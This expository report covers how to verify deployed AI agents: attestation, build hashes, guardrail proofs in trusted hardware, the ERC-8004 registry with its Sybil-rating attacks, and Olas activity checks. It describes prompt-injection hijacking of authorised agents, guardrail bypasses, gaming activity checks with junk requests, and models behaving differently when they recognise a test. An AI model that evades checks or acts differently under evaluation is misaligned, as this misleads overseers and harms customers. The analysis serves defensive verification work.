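# Verifying that a deployed AI agent runs as intended: proof of deployment and proof of behaviour

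## What has to be shown about a deployed agent

An AI agent is a language model together with the code, instructions, tools and permissions that let it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with the available tools, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. Organisations already use agents to answer customers, process documents and write code. Most people who deal with an agent see it only from outside, and have to take its operator's word for what is running and how it behaves.

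Verification means trying to replace that word with evidence. Deployment evidence bears on whether an agent exists, is active, or runs a stated build. A build is everything that determines what the operator deploys, including the model's weights, the agent code, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message), the tools, the serving settings and any guardrails (rules or classifiers that screen the agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls). Behavioural evidence bears on what the agent does or would do, and it must be judged against a specification, which is a written statement of what the agent must and must not do.

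The definition of a build has to be this wide. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026) that two deployments of the same weights count as the same model but may behave differently because their prompts and tools differ.

### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can call a payment tool. Its entire specification is that it must never pay more than 100 euros without human approval. The shop tested and approved build B, which includes a guardrail that checks the amount in each payment call and blocks any call above 100 euros unless a member of staff has approved it.

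The shop is invented, but its worry is a common one. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its AI agent after it confirmed a customer's mistaken belief that a subscription price would more than double. A typo in a company email had started the confusion. Fortune recalled that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. In both cases, the company's own system gave the wrong answer, not an impostor.

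### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash is a short number that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any length. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different number, and if the procedure is sound, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A published hash can therefore identify many gigabytes of model weights, and anyone who holds the file can check it by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the published one.

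A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a text with the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key made the signature and that nobody has altered the text since, but not that the text is true.

An attestation is a signed statement about a system that another party can check without taking the operator's word. It often contains a measurement, which is a hash of the software on a machine, to be compared with a known reference value. The party making the claim is the prover, and the party checking it is the verifier. Both words were used earlier in the theory of computation, where a prover convinces a verifier that a program ran correctly without the verifier having to rerun it (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025, *VET Your Agent*).

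Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, divide the work more finely. Their document, RFC 9334, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many of the internet's technical protocols, and the RFC Editor's *RFC 9334 on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2023) announced it in January 2023. (People sometimes call it an internet standard; its own status is "informational".) It has three main roles:

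- The attester produces evidence about itself.
- The verifier appraises that evidence against a policy.
- The relying party takes the verifier's result and decides what to do.

The verifier also needs a reference value provider to supply the values that acceptable evidence should match, and an endorser, typically the manufacturer, to vouch that the attester can collect and sign evidence properly.

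For the refund agent, the attester would be the server that runs it. The relying party might be the shop's payment provider, which wants to know that the instruction comes from build B before it moves money. The verifier would be a service that the payment provider trusts and that holds the reference hash of B. If the shop fills all three roles itself, the result is only a self-report. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, wants to fix this weakness by separating the roles.

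Under RFC 9334, a verifier can send the attester a nonce, an unpredictable number that the attester must sign along with its evidence. This establishes that the signing happened after the nonce was sent. But the attester's state might change immediately afterwards, as Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge, so even fresh evidence may not describe its current state. The architecture also doesn't prescribe what the evidence contains. Evidence may consist of measurements, configuration data, telemetry or inferences, and a system that passes is in a good state "for some value of 'good'". The shop could send a test report through the same channel as a hash, and the signature would protect the report from tampering but wouldn't improve the test itself.

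### Six claims, and how each can fail

Here are six things that someone might assert about the refund agent, in order of how much a customer would learn from them about its conduct:

1. It is registered.
2. It is active.
3. It runs build B.
4. Its guardrail ran on this request.
5. This action took place.
6. It keeps to the specification across the requests it will meet.

The agent is not registered if it has no entry, or if someone other than the shop made the entry. An entry can easily remain after the agent stops running. If the shop switches the agent off in March and nobody removes the entry, the agent is still registered in June but inactive.

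An agent may have a valid entry and answer every message even though the shop has moved it to a cheaper model or a developer has edited its system prompt. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, staged this kind of change in a simulated federation of organisations whose agents send one another requests. When they replaced an agent's model with GPT-3.5-Turbo, checks on keys and certificates stopped none of the attempts, because the agent's key and certificate had not changed and the substitute model did the job. Once the system also compared the running model with the approved one, it stopped every attempt. With an edited system prompt, the share of attacks stopped rose from 27 percent, when only the model's own refusals stopped any, to 100 percent. The simulation somewhat overstates how well the check works, because the check ran in the same process as the agent,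 with no hostile machine in between. In the software package that Nguyen and Husain released, the calling agent's own host reports which build is running, and a compromised host can send a false report.

Even if the build is B, guardrail included, this request may have bypassed the guardrail. B's code might skip screening when the classifier takes too long, or a nightly batch job might reach the payment tool by another route. An attestation at start-up covers what the machine loaded, so it does not show whether the guardrail screened this request. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) therefore describes a fresh attestation for every user input. A trusted execution environment (a hardware-isolated area that runs code and can sign a measurement of it) ties each attestation to a hash of that input and the response.

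The guardrail may run and approve a refund of 80 euros that is never made. The payment call may have failed, or the model may have written "I have refunded 80 euros" without making one. Such a statement is model output and can be false. A signed action record, which is a tamper-evident log entry that records what the agent did and under which policy, would be better evidence. The payment provider's own accounts would be better still.

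Proving one claim on the list does not necessarily prove the others. A record of the 80-euro refund can be accurate even if the build claim is false. Sokolov points out that every field in a signed action record comes from the software whose integrity is in question. The signature establishes that the holder of a certain key made the record, but not what program held the key. He tested a remedy on an emulated security chip, binding the record to a measurement of the platform. When he altered the stand-in measurement for the model, the platform check failed, but the action still counted as authorised. Conversely, even a flawless platform attestation does not show whether anybody authorised the action.

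It remains to show that the agent meets its specification. In one case, a British customer asks for a refund in pounds, and the agent pays out 99 pounds, which is worth more than 100 euros. The guardrail allows the payment because it compares 99 with 100 and ignores the currency. The agent has broken its one rule, even though the registry entry is current, the agent is active, the build is B, the guardrail ran, and the payment took place.

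That case needed no attacker, but attackers make the problem worse. Otsuka and colleagues describe an agent taken over mid-session by prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the data an agent reads. Its token is still correctly signed and its model hash still matches. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) start from the same case in *Attestation is All You Need*, and call it the hijacked authorized agent. It has a legitimate user's full credentials, so it passes checks on identity and permission. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, their system stopped 51 percent of prompt-injection attempts with no defences on, and 52 percent with all four blocking layers on, including the one that confirms the build. They had not designed any of those layers against prompt injection, and they report the result as a limitation. The models they tested were small and are now old, so the 51 percent is a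 poor guide to current systems, but the layers' failure to improve on it does not depend on the models' size or age.

### One artefact, or every request to come

The first five claims concern one artefact or one event. *Binding Agent ID* (2025), which proposes cryptographic proofs of an agent's execution, sets out the form of such a claim exactly. Its protocol proves that

P(x_pub, x_prv) = y and CommitProg(P) = C_P,

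where P is the agent program, x_pub and x_prv are its public and private inputs, y is its output, and C_P is a commitment to the program, which does the work of a hash. Each symbol names one thing. If the proof checks out, then this program produced this output from these inputs, and the question is closed, given the cryptography. Nothing follows about any other input.

The claim about the specification has a different shape:

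for every request x that the agent will meet, B's conduct on x satisfies the specification.

It covers requests that no customer has written yet. One bad refund refutes it, and ten thousand good ones leave it unproved.

Confirming the hash identifies the program, but someone still has to run or analyse the program to learn how it behaves. A deterministic program has only one table of inputs and outputs, but nobody can read that table off the hash. Language-model agents usually have no such single table, because they choose their output partly at random, and the same request can end in a refund today and a refusal tomorrow. A claim about their behaviour is therefore a claim about probabilities. Reid and colleagues separate capability, success under given conditions, from reliability, success across repeated trials, and they add that small changes in wording can alter what a model does. Nguyen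 and Husain allowed for both random variation and wording by giving each attack five wordings and running each wording three times on each of five models. The same prompt-injection case failed 93 percent of the time against one model and never failed against two others.

Support for a behavioural claim usually comes from testing, monitoring, or proof over a restricted system. Testing uses a sample of requests in advance, while monitoring observes the agent handling real ones. Li and colleagues built a monitor for agents on scientific computing clusters that intercepts an agent's system calls and compares them with declared limits on resources such as files, network connections and tools. They call the result "behavioral attestation", which is a fair name because the evidence is signed and concerns conduct, but it covers only past conduct. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes a similar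 limit in its definition of a "coherence failure", which occurs when behaviour observed within a stated window of time does not fit the agent's registered configuration, so the definition does not cover behaviour outside that window.

Proof becomes feasible when the claim concerns a smaller part of the system. Suppose a few lines of ordinary code in the payment tool refuse any call for an amount above 100 unless it includes a valid approval code. A programmer can read those lines and prove that no such call will ever go through without one, whatever the request and whatever the model produces. This guarantee about future behaviour is useful to the shop, but it covers only the amount field of one tool, so a payment of 99 pounds can still go through without approval.

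The same shrinkage appears in Nguyen and Husain's figures. A rule in code that forbade writing to another organisation's records raised the share of such attacks stopped from 16 to 71 percent. It missed the rest because it applied only when the agent called one particular function. A rule against processing a transaction twice reached only 75 percent because it looked for the transaction's identifier, which some models left out.

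### The argument that joins them

The payment provider wants to get from evidence about B to an expectation about next month's refunds. The argument it needs has four premises:

1. The running build is B.
2. B broke the specification at a rate of at most e in testing.
3. Deployment resembles the tests.
4. The specification says what its author intended.

If all four premises hold, the agent should act against its author's intention at a rate of about e or less. Any one premise can be false while the other three are true, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

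Deployment evidence has to show that the running build is B. This takes a hash and an attestation, with a fresh attestation whenever the build could have changed. The attester also has to measure every part of B that the testers tested. Nguyen and Husain's check covers the model, a pinned tool (by its module and function name) and a hash of the system prompt, but omits the program binary, the container and the host machine. Sokolov notes that tying an attestation to a particular model version requires the operator to include the model itself in the measurement, which not all deployments do. If the hash leaves out the serving settings, the shop can change them without changing the hash, and the test results may no longer apply.

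The failure rate in testing needs a test record that lists the requests, the number of repetitions, the hash tested, and who decided what counted as a breach. The rate e is an estimate from a sample, and its margin of error depends on the sample's size. The judging can also be wrong. In Nguyen and Husain's experiments, a panel of five models decided whether each attack had succeeded, and four of the five were also among the models under test. The judges agreed on 96 percent of their votes, which suggests that they were consistent but is weaker evidence that they were independent.

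Resemblance between deployment and tests is where a small gap can do a lot of damage. Let a fraction d of live requests be of a kind that the tests left out, and let the rest match the tests exactly. Nothing is known about the agent's conduct on the new kind, so in the worst case it breaks the rule every time, and

overall rate of breaches ≤ (1 − d) × e + d.

Say the shop found a breach rate of 0.1 percent in tests that contained only euro refunds, and that 2 percent of real customers want pounds. The bound is then about 2.1 percent, or up to 210 breaches in 10,000 refunds a month, where the tested rate would give 10. Even 10 breaches would violate a specification that says "never". Test results can support a claim that breaches are rare, but to show that they never happen, the shop needs something like the code in the payment tool, with its narrower property. Evidence that the tests match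 real use comes from comparing live requests with the test set and monitoring what happens on those that do not fit. The calculation is unreliable against attackers, who choose their requests and can send as many as they like. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also makes it unreliable, because a model that acts differently when it recognises a test makes the results misleading even where the requests match word for word. An agent that keeps a memory also changes as it works. Otsuka and colleagues call any assessment at the point of enrolment incomplete for this reason, as the same weights can behave differently with a different history.

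People have to judge whether the specification matches what its author intended. For example, a shop's specification may forbid the agent to refund more than 100 euros without approval. A customer returns a coat that cost 180 euros, and the agent refunds it in two payments of 90. The shop's owner would surely say that this broke the rule, but the specification doesn't state whether the limit applies per payment, per order or per customer. Useful evidence would be a review by people who know what the rule is for, worked examples of hard cases, and complaints from staff who notice the lost money. More testing will not supply this evidence, because the testers score the agent against the same specification. If they read the limit as applying to each payment, they will mark both refunds as correct, and no number of split refunds will raise e.

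## Proof that an agent exists and is active: the ERC-8004 registry and Olas staking

The easiest of the six claims about the refund agent to support are that it is registered and that it is active. Two blockchain-based schemes are meant to let strangers check these claims without asking the operator. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, which makes it very hard for any one company to alter an old entry. A smart contract is a program on such a ledger that anyone can call and whose results everyone can see. ERC-8004 uses smart contracts to keep a public directory of agents, with ratings attached. Olas, a network of automated services, uses them to reward people for keeping agents active.

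### One agent's path through ERC-8004

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed the directory in August 2025 as an addition to A2A, a protocol that agents from different companies use to send one another tasks. The directory opened on the main Ethereum network on 29 January 2026 (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*). The proposal was still a draft in June 2026, when *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) compared it with other protocols.

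ERC-8004 has three registries, each a smart contract deployed once per blockchain. The identity registry lists agents, the reputation registry collects ratings from their clients, and the validation registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks.

Suppose the online shop wants its customers' software agents to find its refund agent. The shop calls the identity registry's "register" function from its wallet, a blockchain account that it controls with a private key. The contract creates a token of the type used for digital collectibles and gives it the next free number, say 4711. That number, the blockchain's number and the registry's address together identify the agent worldwide. The token points to a registration file that the shop writes itself, which contains a name, a description, the addresses at which the agent accepts requests, and the kinds of trust evidence that the shop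 says it supports. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) points out that these service addresses and other operational details are stored outside the ledger. Anyone studying the registry therefore has to fetch them separately.

A customer's agent finds number 4711, reads the file, sends a request to the address in it and receives 80 euros. It can then call the reputation registry to leave feedback, which consists of a number and up to two free-text tags for what the number measures, such as "successRate". It may add a link to a file with evidence, such as a payment reference. The customer can later revoke the rating, which flags it without deleting it. Anyone may attach a response, so the shop could answer a complaint by linking to proof that it paid.

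The shop could also submit a piece of the agent's work for validation. A validator might rerun the job with its own money at stake, check a zero-knowledge proof (a cryptographic proof that someone did a computation correctly), or check an attestation from a trusted execution environment. It would then record its verdict. An earlier version of the specification, which Ethereum published, allows only the agent's owner or operator to request validation and requires them to name the validator. The shop would therefore choose its own validator, and anyone reading the verdict would have to find out separately whether that validator is any good.

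A registration shows only that whoever controlled a particular wallet made an entry, and that the entry points to a particular file. According to the ERC-8004 specification, the protocol "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious", and it relies on ratings, validation and hardware attestation to address that question.

The entry also does not reliably identify one particular agent. The registration file does not have to include a hash of the build, so the shop can replace the model behind number 4711 without changing the entry. If the token points to an ordinary web address, the shop can also rewrite the file without any change appearing on the ledger. The token is transferable and ratings attach to its number, so someone who bought 4711 from the shop would take over the ratings that the shop's agent had earned.

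### What the registrations contained

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, the three blockchains with the most registrations, from launch to 13 May 2026. They counted 173,473 registered agents and fetched the registration files. On Ethereum, 53 percent of the entries had never pointed to a file, compared with 37 percent on Base and 9 percent on BNB Smart Chain.

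Only 3 percent of the agents on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid file with at least one service endpoint, an address where the agent is supposed to accept requests. Based on these rounded shares, that is about 12,000 agents, or 7 percent of the total. Xiong and colleagues call the endpoints "live" in their abstract, but in the body they classify an agent by whether its file declares a service. A declared endpoint may not answer, so the number of working agents could be smaller. It could also be larger, because they fetched the files once, at the end of the period, and did not count agents whose files were unavailable at that moment.

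Many empty entries have innocent explanations. Owners may reserve a number before they have anything to run, which Xiong and colleagues accept as legitimate, and some platforms register agents in bulk on behalf of others. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 48 percent of the agents. But few owners complete their entries later. Of the Ethereum agents that received a file address after registration, 92 percent received it within a day, so an entry that has been blank for a month will probably stay blank. The descriptions also suggest mass production, since the 50 most common texts covered 77 percent of the about 98,700 agents with a usable description.

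*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 identities across 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026. Its totals come from a public interface to the registry, and its figures for Ethereum and Base are lower than those Xiong and colleagues obtained for May, so the difference between the two studies' totals does not measure growth. Both studies found that registration exceeds use. In August, BNB Smart Chain had 62 percent of the identities but 2 percent of the feedback. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a similar finding by Mafrur and Khusumanegara.

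Jin and colleagues also checked for activity. They sampled agents whose files advertise a tool service, traced them to 605 wallets on three blockchains, and found that 445 of the wallets (74 percent) had sent at least one successful transaction since the start of the year. A transaction is better evidence of activity than a registration, but it shows that the wallet was active, not necessarily the agent. Where the registry gave no separate wallet for an agent, they used its owner's, and a person who holds the key can send a transaction by hand.

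### Ratings as evidence of conduct

Ratings come from clients who have dealt with the agent, but even truthful ratings can favour an agent that breaks its rule. An honest rating records what the client thought of the result, and the client may not know or care about the specification. The British customer who received 99 pounds without approval got what they asked for and could reasonably give the refund agent 100 out of 100, while a customer whom the agent correctly made wait for approval might give it 40.

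The ratings in the registry have more basic problems. In early drafts of ERC-8004, a client could leave feedback only if the agent had authorised that client when accepting a task. The current contract lets any account rate an agent, except the agent's owner and authorised operators. This change stopped agents from choosing who could rate them, but it also removed the only built-in link between a rating and a job. A rater may attach proof of payment, but the contract neither requires nor checks it. The table gives Xiong and colleagues' results for the three blockchains.

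| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged records are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

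Because reviewers might have paid for a service without attaching the proof, Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar transfer that clients use to pay agents. Only 6.2 percent had, and some of those transfers may have gone to someone other than the agent the reviewer rated.

A Sybil is one of many accounts that a single person operates while posing as a crowd. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers by grouping accounts whose first money traced back to the same source. A shared source suggests common control but doesn't prove it, since an exchange may send the first money to thousands of unrelated customers. The flagged percentages could include some innocent reviewers.

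The behaviour of the largest groups is unlikely to be a coincidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. These ratings made up about three quarters of all feedback on that chain, and 73 percent of them were scores of 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 never made another transaction.

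Flagged ratings can lower an agent's score as well as raise it, so the motive is not always flattery. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

The numbers are also hard to interpret, because the specification leaves the tags to developers and sets no scale. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, the median is 4 and the upper quartile is 86, so some raters evidently used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100. On Base, the 732 records tagged "revenues" have an average value of about 1,640. A mean over records like these doesn't measure anything in particular.

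If scores reflected how an agent behaves, an agent that scores well on one blockchain should tend to score well on another. Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found a correlation of 0.05, which is practically none. Most of those agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which left little variation to correlate, but the result still doesn't support treating the scores as a measure of conduct.

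### How one rating moves a mean

The reputation contract has a function that returns the mean of an agent's ratings. Because the contract accepts any rating between minus 10^38 and plus 10^38, one rater can set the mean.

Say an agent has n ratings with mean m, so that they add up to nm. An attacker adds one rating, x. The new mean is

(nm + x) / (n + 1).

The attacker wants this to equal some target t. Solving for x gives

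x = (n + 1)t − nm.

Suppose the refund agent has 40 ratings with a mean of 95, and a competitor wants to lower the mean to 20. The competitor can do this by submitting a single rating of x = 41 × 20 − 40 × 95 = −2,980. The same formula gives the rating needed to raise a bad agent to the top. A long record doesn't protect an agent, because the required value grows only in proportion to the number of ratings and remains vastly smaller than the limit. Xiong and colleagues apply the formula to the most-rated agent in their data, which had 1,552 ratings and a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero.

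An obvious repair is to limit ratings to a range of 0 to 100. The attacker then needs several ratings to raise a score. To lift the mean from m to t with ratings of 100, the number required is

k = n(t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up.

An agent with 10 ratings and a mean of 80 would need 10 perfect ratings to reach 90. But most agents have so few ratings that this limit hardly matters. Among ratings that appear to use a 0-to-100 scale, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each blockchain needed one perfect rating to reach 90.

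They recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, because an attacker must corrupt about half the ratings to control a median. This would stop an attacker from skewing the score with a single absurd value, but it would do little for an agent with a short record as long as new accounts are nearly free. Rated agents on Base have about four ratings on average. If all four are honest, an attacker can control the median by adding five false ones, which cost roughly 1.4 cents in transaction fees. The incentive to cheat is already clear under the present contract, since agents on Base with payments that the researchers could trace had received a median of $0.70, about 259 times the price of a rating.

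The ERC-8004 specification does not present the plain mean as a measure of trust, and it warns that unfiltered scores are open to Sybil attacks. It expects users to select reviewers they trust, and other companies to build services that rate reviewers. If a payment provider counted only ratings from ten shops it knew, almost none of the attacks above would work. But the provider would then be relying on its knowledge of those shops, and the registry would only be a convenient place to collect their ratings. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the general services for rating reviewers that the specification expects do not yet exist.

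They also propose requiring each rating to refer to a real payment or an attested task, and capping influence per funder instead of per account. Those changes would make it much harder to invent clients, but a rating would still be an opinion about one job from someone who may never have seen the specification.

Validation was meant to provide the stronger evidence for high-stakes work, but Xiong and colleagues saw no validation registry operating on the main networks of the three blockchains during their study.

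### Olas: rewards for staying active

Registration doesn't show whether an agent is running. Olas addresses this by paying for activity. *Olas Staking & Proof of Active Agent*, the network's white paper by Moscatiello, Minarsch and colleagues, calls the method "Proof of Active Agent". ERC-8004 and Olas already overlap a little. On Base, an Olas contract holds 605 ERC-8004 identities, each linked to a service in Olas's own registry.

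An agent goes through the process as follows:

1. The owner registers a service with Olas and receives a token for it. The operator, who actually runs the software, registers an agent instance under that service. For the trading agents described below, owner and operator are the same person.
2. The owner pays a security deposit, and the operator posts a bond. The system can confiscate the bond as a penalty, but not the deposit.
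3. The owner transfers the service's token to a staking contract, which holds it while the service takes part.
4. At set intervals, the contract runs an activity check, which tests whether the agent has done a minimum amount of something since the last one.
5. If the agent passes, the service earns a reward for the period. If it fails, it earns nothing, and if it stays inactive for longer than the contract allows, it faces eviction.

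Anyone can design a staking contract, and its settings cannot change after deployment. Holders of the OLAS token vote on how to divide newly created tokens among the contracts. A smart contract cannot start itself, so something outside the blockchain has to trigger each check. The agent's own software usually does this, which makes the agent the prover. The risk is limited because the check uses numbers from the ledger, which the agent cannot edit.

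The main example in the white paper is an agent that trades in prediction markets, where people bet on questions such as the outcome of an election. Before it trades, the agent can send a question to a service called a Mech, which looks up recent news and asks a language model for the probability of each outcome. The Olas community wanted its traders to consult language models, so the activity check counts requests to the Mech. Moscatiello and colleagues describe the contract as rewarding traders according to performance, but the check they specify involves only this count. Let N be the number of requests that the agent has made since it began. The agent passes if

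N(end of period) − N(start of period) ≥ q,

where q is the minimum that the contract's designer has chosen.

### Passing the check with useless requests

Imagine that q is 10 requests a day, a request costs 1 cent, and the reward is 1 dollar a day. (All three figures are invented.) An operator writes a script of a few lines that asks the Mech ten times each morning whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The script throws the answers away and never places a trade. N rises by 10, the agent passes, and the operator makes 90 cents a day, less transaction fees and the cost of tying up the stake. More generally, useless requests pay whenever

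R > qc + s,

with R as the reward per period, c as the price of one request, and s as those other costs. Meanwhile, another operator's agent asks six well-chosen questions, makes six profitable trades, and gets no reward because 6 is less than 10.

Operators who trade with their own money have a reason to use the answers well, since good predictions earn more than bad ones. But that incentive comes from the prediction market, not the check, and it rewards only profit. If an owner told an agent never to bet more than 5 dollars on one question, and it bet 500 and won, it would make money and pass the check while violating its specification.

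For an organisation that only wants more traffic, the count may be good enough, because even useless requests add to traffic. The white paper's evidence of success is also a measure of activity. Moscatiello and colleagues report that Olas agents made more than 10 percent of the transactions from Safe wallets, a type of smart-contract account, on the Gnosis blockchain. This shows that the agents were active, but not whether they traded well.

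The check does not establish that an AI system did the work, either. The contract checks requests from an address, and a person clicking a button ten times a day produces the same ledger entries as a language model or the sunrise script. Moscatiello and colleagues write that the mechanism can cover "any type of agent, including humans", and they present this as an advantage because people and software could work together towards the same goal.

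Moscatiello and colleagues recognise that simple counting suits only activity that the blockchain itself records. For harder tasks, such as fetching news or running a model elsewhere, they propose adding zero-knowledge proofs or fraud proofs, which would make false reports harder. With a fraud proof, someone states a result and the system accepts it unless another party successfully challenges it within a set time. They would apply this idea to a second Olas agent, which opens new prediction markets. The zero-knowledge proof would show that the agent had created a certain number of markets, and the fraud proof would let others dispute that number. Both would make the count more reliable, but they would not show whether anyone needed the new markets, which could duplicate existing ones.

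Choosing something better to count would help more. The white paper suggests that the check on this market-opening agent could count only markets that contain enough money for people to trade. An operator could still pass with junk markets, but cheating would cost more because the operator would have to tie up funds in each one. The check would also be closer to measuring what its designers care about.

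### Health checks and heartbeats

Ordinary software has long had simpler ways to show that it is running. In a health check, a supervising program regularly asks each process whether it is alive and ready for work. With heartbeats, each process sends a short message at a fixed interval, and the supervisor raises an alarm when the messages stop. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common heartbeat format for AI agents, as a draft for discussion. Each agent declares its interval, and a status server marks it as unreachable after two and a half intervals of silence, or 25 seconds for an agent with a ten-second interval.

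A heartbeat is a much better test of whether something is running now than either blockchain scheme. An ERC-8004 entry does not expire when the agent stops. An Olas agent can satisfy some staking contracts by running for a few hours a day, so an agent that passed its last check may have stopped hours ago. Heartbeats also cost almost nothing, whereas the Olas check requires a stake and transaction fees.

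The blockchain schemes give strangers better evidence than heartbeats do. The agent's operator usually runs the server that receives the heartbeats, so a customer would have to trust the operator's account of them. An Olas request count is on a public ledger, where the operator cannot add requests afterwards. Gosmar and colleagues recommend signing heartbeats in set-ups where no component checks the senders' credentials. A signature stops an outsider from sending heartbeats in the agent's name. Their format also numbers the messages, which exposes old ones that someone resends. Neither measure verifies the agent's own report that it is healthy.

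A process can also keep sending heartbeats after its work has stopped, for example if one part of the program handles the messages and another is stuck. To detect this, Gosmar and colleagues use a progress counter that the agent must raise each time it completes a step, such as a model call or a tool call. If a task is under way and the counter does not change for too long, the server marks the agent as stalled. Tasks that are waiting for a person are exempt, so the refund agent would not be marked as stalled while a member of staff considered a 150-euro refund. The counter resembles the Olas check, except that the agent keeps the count itself. It has the same weakness, because a loop of pointless model calls would raise it.

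Gosmar and colleagues concede that no liveness test is enough on its own against an agent that an attacker has taken over, because the agent can keep sending correct-looking heartbeats indefinitely. They therefore use reports from other components. A guardrail that detects possible prompt injection can mark the agent as quarantined, and the agent's own messages cannot clear that mark. If other agents report that it repeatedly fails to answer, the server displays their reports beside the agent's own claim to be healthy. The useful evidence comes from components that have observed the agent's output or interacted with it, and its quality depends on what they check for. During the 99-pound refund, build B's guardrail would raise no alarm, and the agent would send its heartbeats on time, raise its progress counter and report the task as completed.

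## Hardware attestation of a running agent: Proof-of-Guardrail

A registry entry, a staking reward and a heartbeat do not show which program produced a given answer. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide this evidence, because its hardware hashes a program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the operator is not supposed to be able to read. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, a short paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, applies this method to agents. Most of its authors work at Sahara AI, some jointly with the University of Southern California.

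*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, by a team at Sahara AI, addresses the problem of developers who advertise a guardrail but don't run it. In a hypothetical example on the paper's web page, a company called ALICE advertises an investment chatbot with fact-checked answers, but has switched off the fact checker and told the model, in its system prompt, to promote ALICE shares. Customers can't see either. Publishing the whole agent would reveal both, but developers treat their prompts as trade secrets. The team instead proposes publishing the guardrail, keeping the agent private, and having the hardware sign evidence that the guardrail ran.

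### From loading the program to checking the signature

The public part is a wrapper program, f. It contains the guardrail, g, and all of the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs pass through it. The private agent enters f as a secret input, s. If x is the user's message and r is the response, then r = f(x, s). The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer loads f into an enclave, the isolated area that the TEE provides. As f loads, the TEE records the measurement m, a hash of the program.
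2. The developer passes the private agent to f. This happens after the measurement, so m does not depend on the agent.
3. The user sends x. The wrapper runs the agent, applies g, and arrives at r.
4. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r) and asks the TEE for an attestation document, σ. The document contains m and d. The TEE signs it with a key that a chain of certificates ties to the company behind the platform, in this case Amazon Web Services.
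5. The user receives r and σ, and checks that the signature is valid, that m is the value expected for the published f, and that hashing x and r gives d.

All three checks are necessary. If the user didn't check the signature, anyone could write a document with the right numbers. If the user didn't check m, a program with no guardrail could run in a genuine enclave and obtain a valid signature. If the user didn't check d, the developer could attach one valid document to any number of other responses.

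The hardware signs whatever short piece of data the program supplies as d, without checking it. The value of d is informative only because m identifies f, and anyone can read in f's source code that f computes d from a response that g has screened. If that code has a flaw, the signature will still be valid, but the conclusion that g screened the response may be false.

The user also needs to know the expected value of m. They can build the enclave's software image from the source code and compute its hash, or they can use a value the developer has published and trust that it matches the published code. The check itself takes only about 5 milliseconds once the user has the expected value, but few customers of an online shop will build an enclave image to get it.

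### The OpenClaw prototype

The Sahara AI team built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run tools and answer messages on its owner's behalf. They ran the agent with GPT-5.1 on the messaging service Telegram. Inside the enclave, the agent could reach a model only through a local server that applied the guardrail. The team tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki is a tool that finds the factual claims in a response and checks them by searching the web.

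Proof-of-Guardrail tested its proofs by changing a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials), a random byte of the attestation document (100 trials) or the response shown to the user (100 trials). Verification failed every time, as it should. These trials test whether the hashing and signing were implemented correctly. None of them involved a developer who leaves the software unchanged and designs an agent to get round the guardrail.

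The enclave slowed the agent down:

| Step | In the enclave | Ordinary server | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 29.7% |
| Writing the response (same dataset) | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 27.8% |
| Writing the response (same dataset) | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 24.8% |

The team reports an average slowdown of 34 percent, which matches the mean of the two Llama Guard rows. The mean of all four rows is 30 percent. Times varied widely between requests (2.83 ± 1.66 seconds in the second row), so neither average is precise. Producing the attestation document adds another tenth of a second. A person chatting with a bot would hardly notice the delay, and Loki's fact check already takes about 15 seconds.

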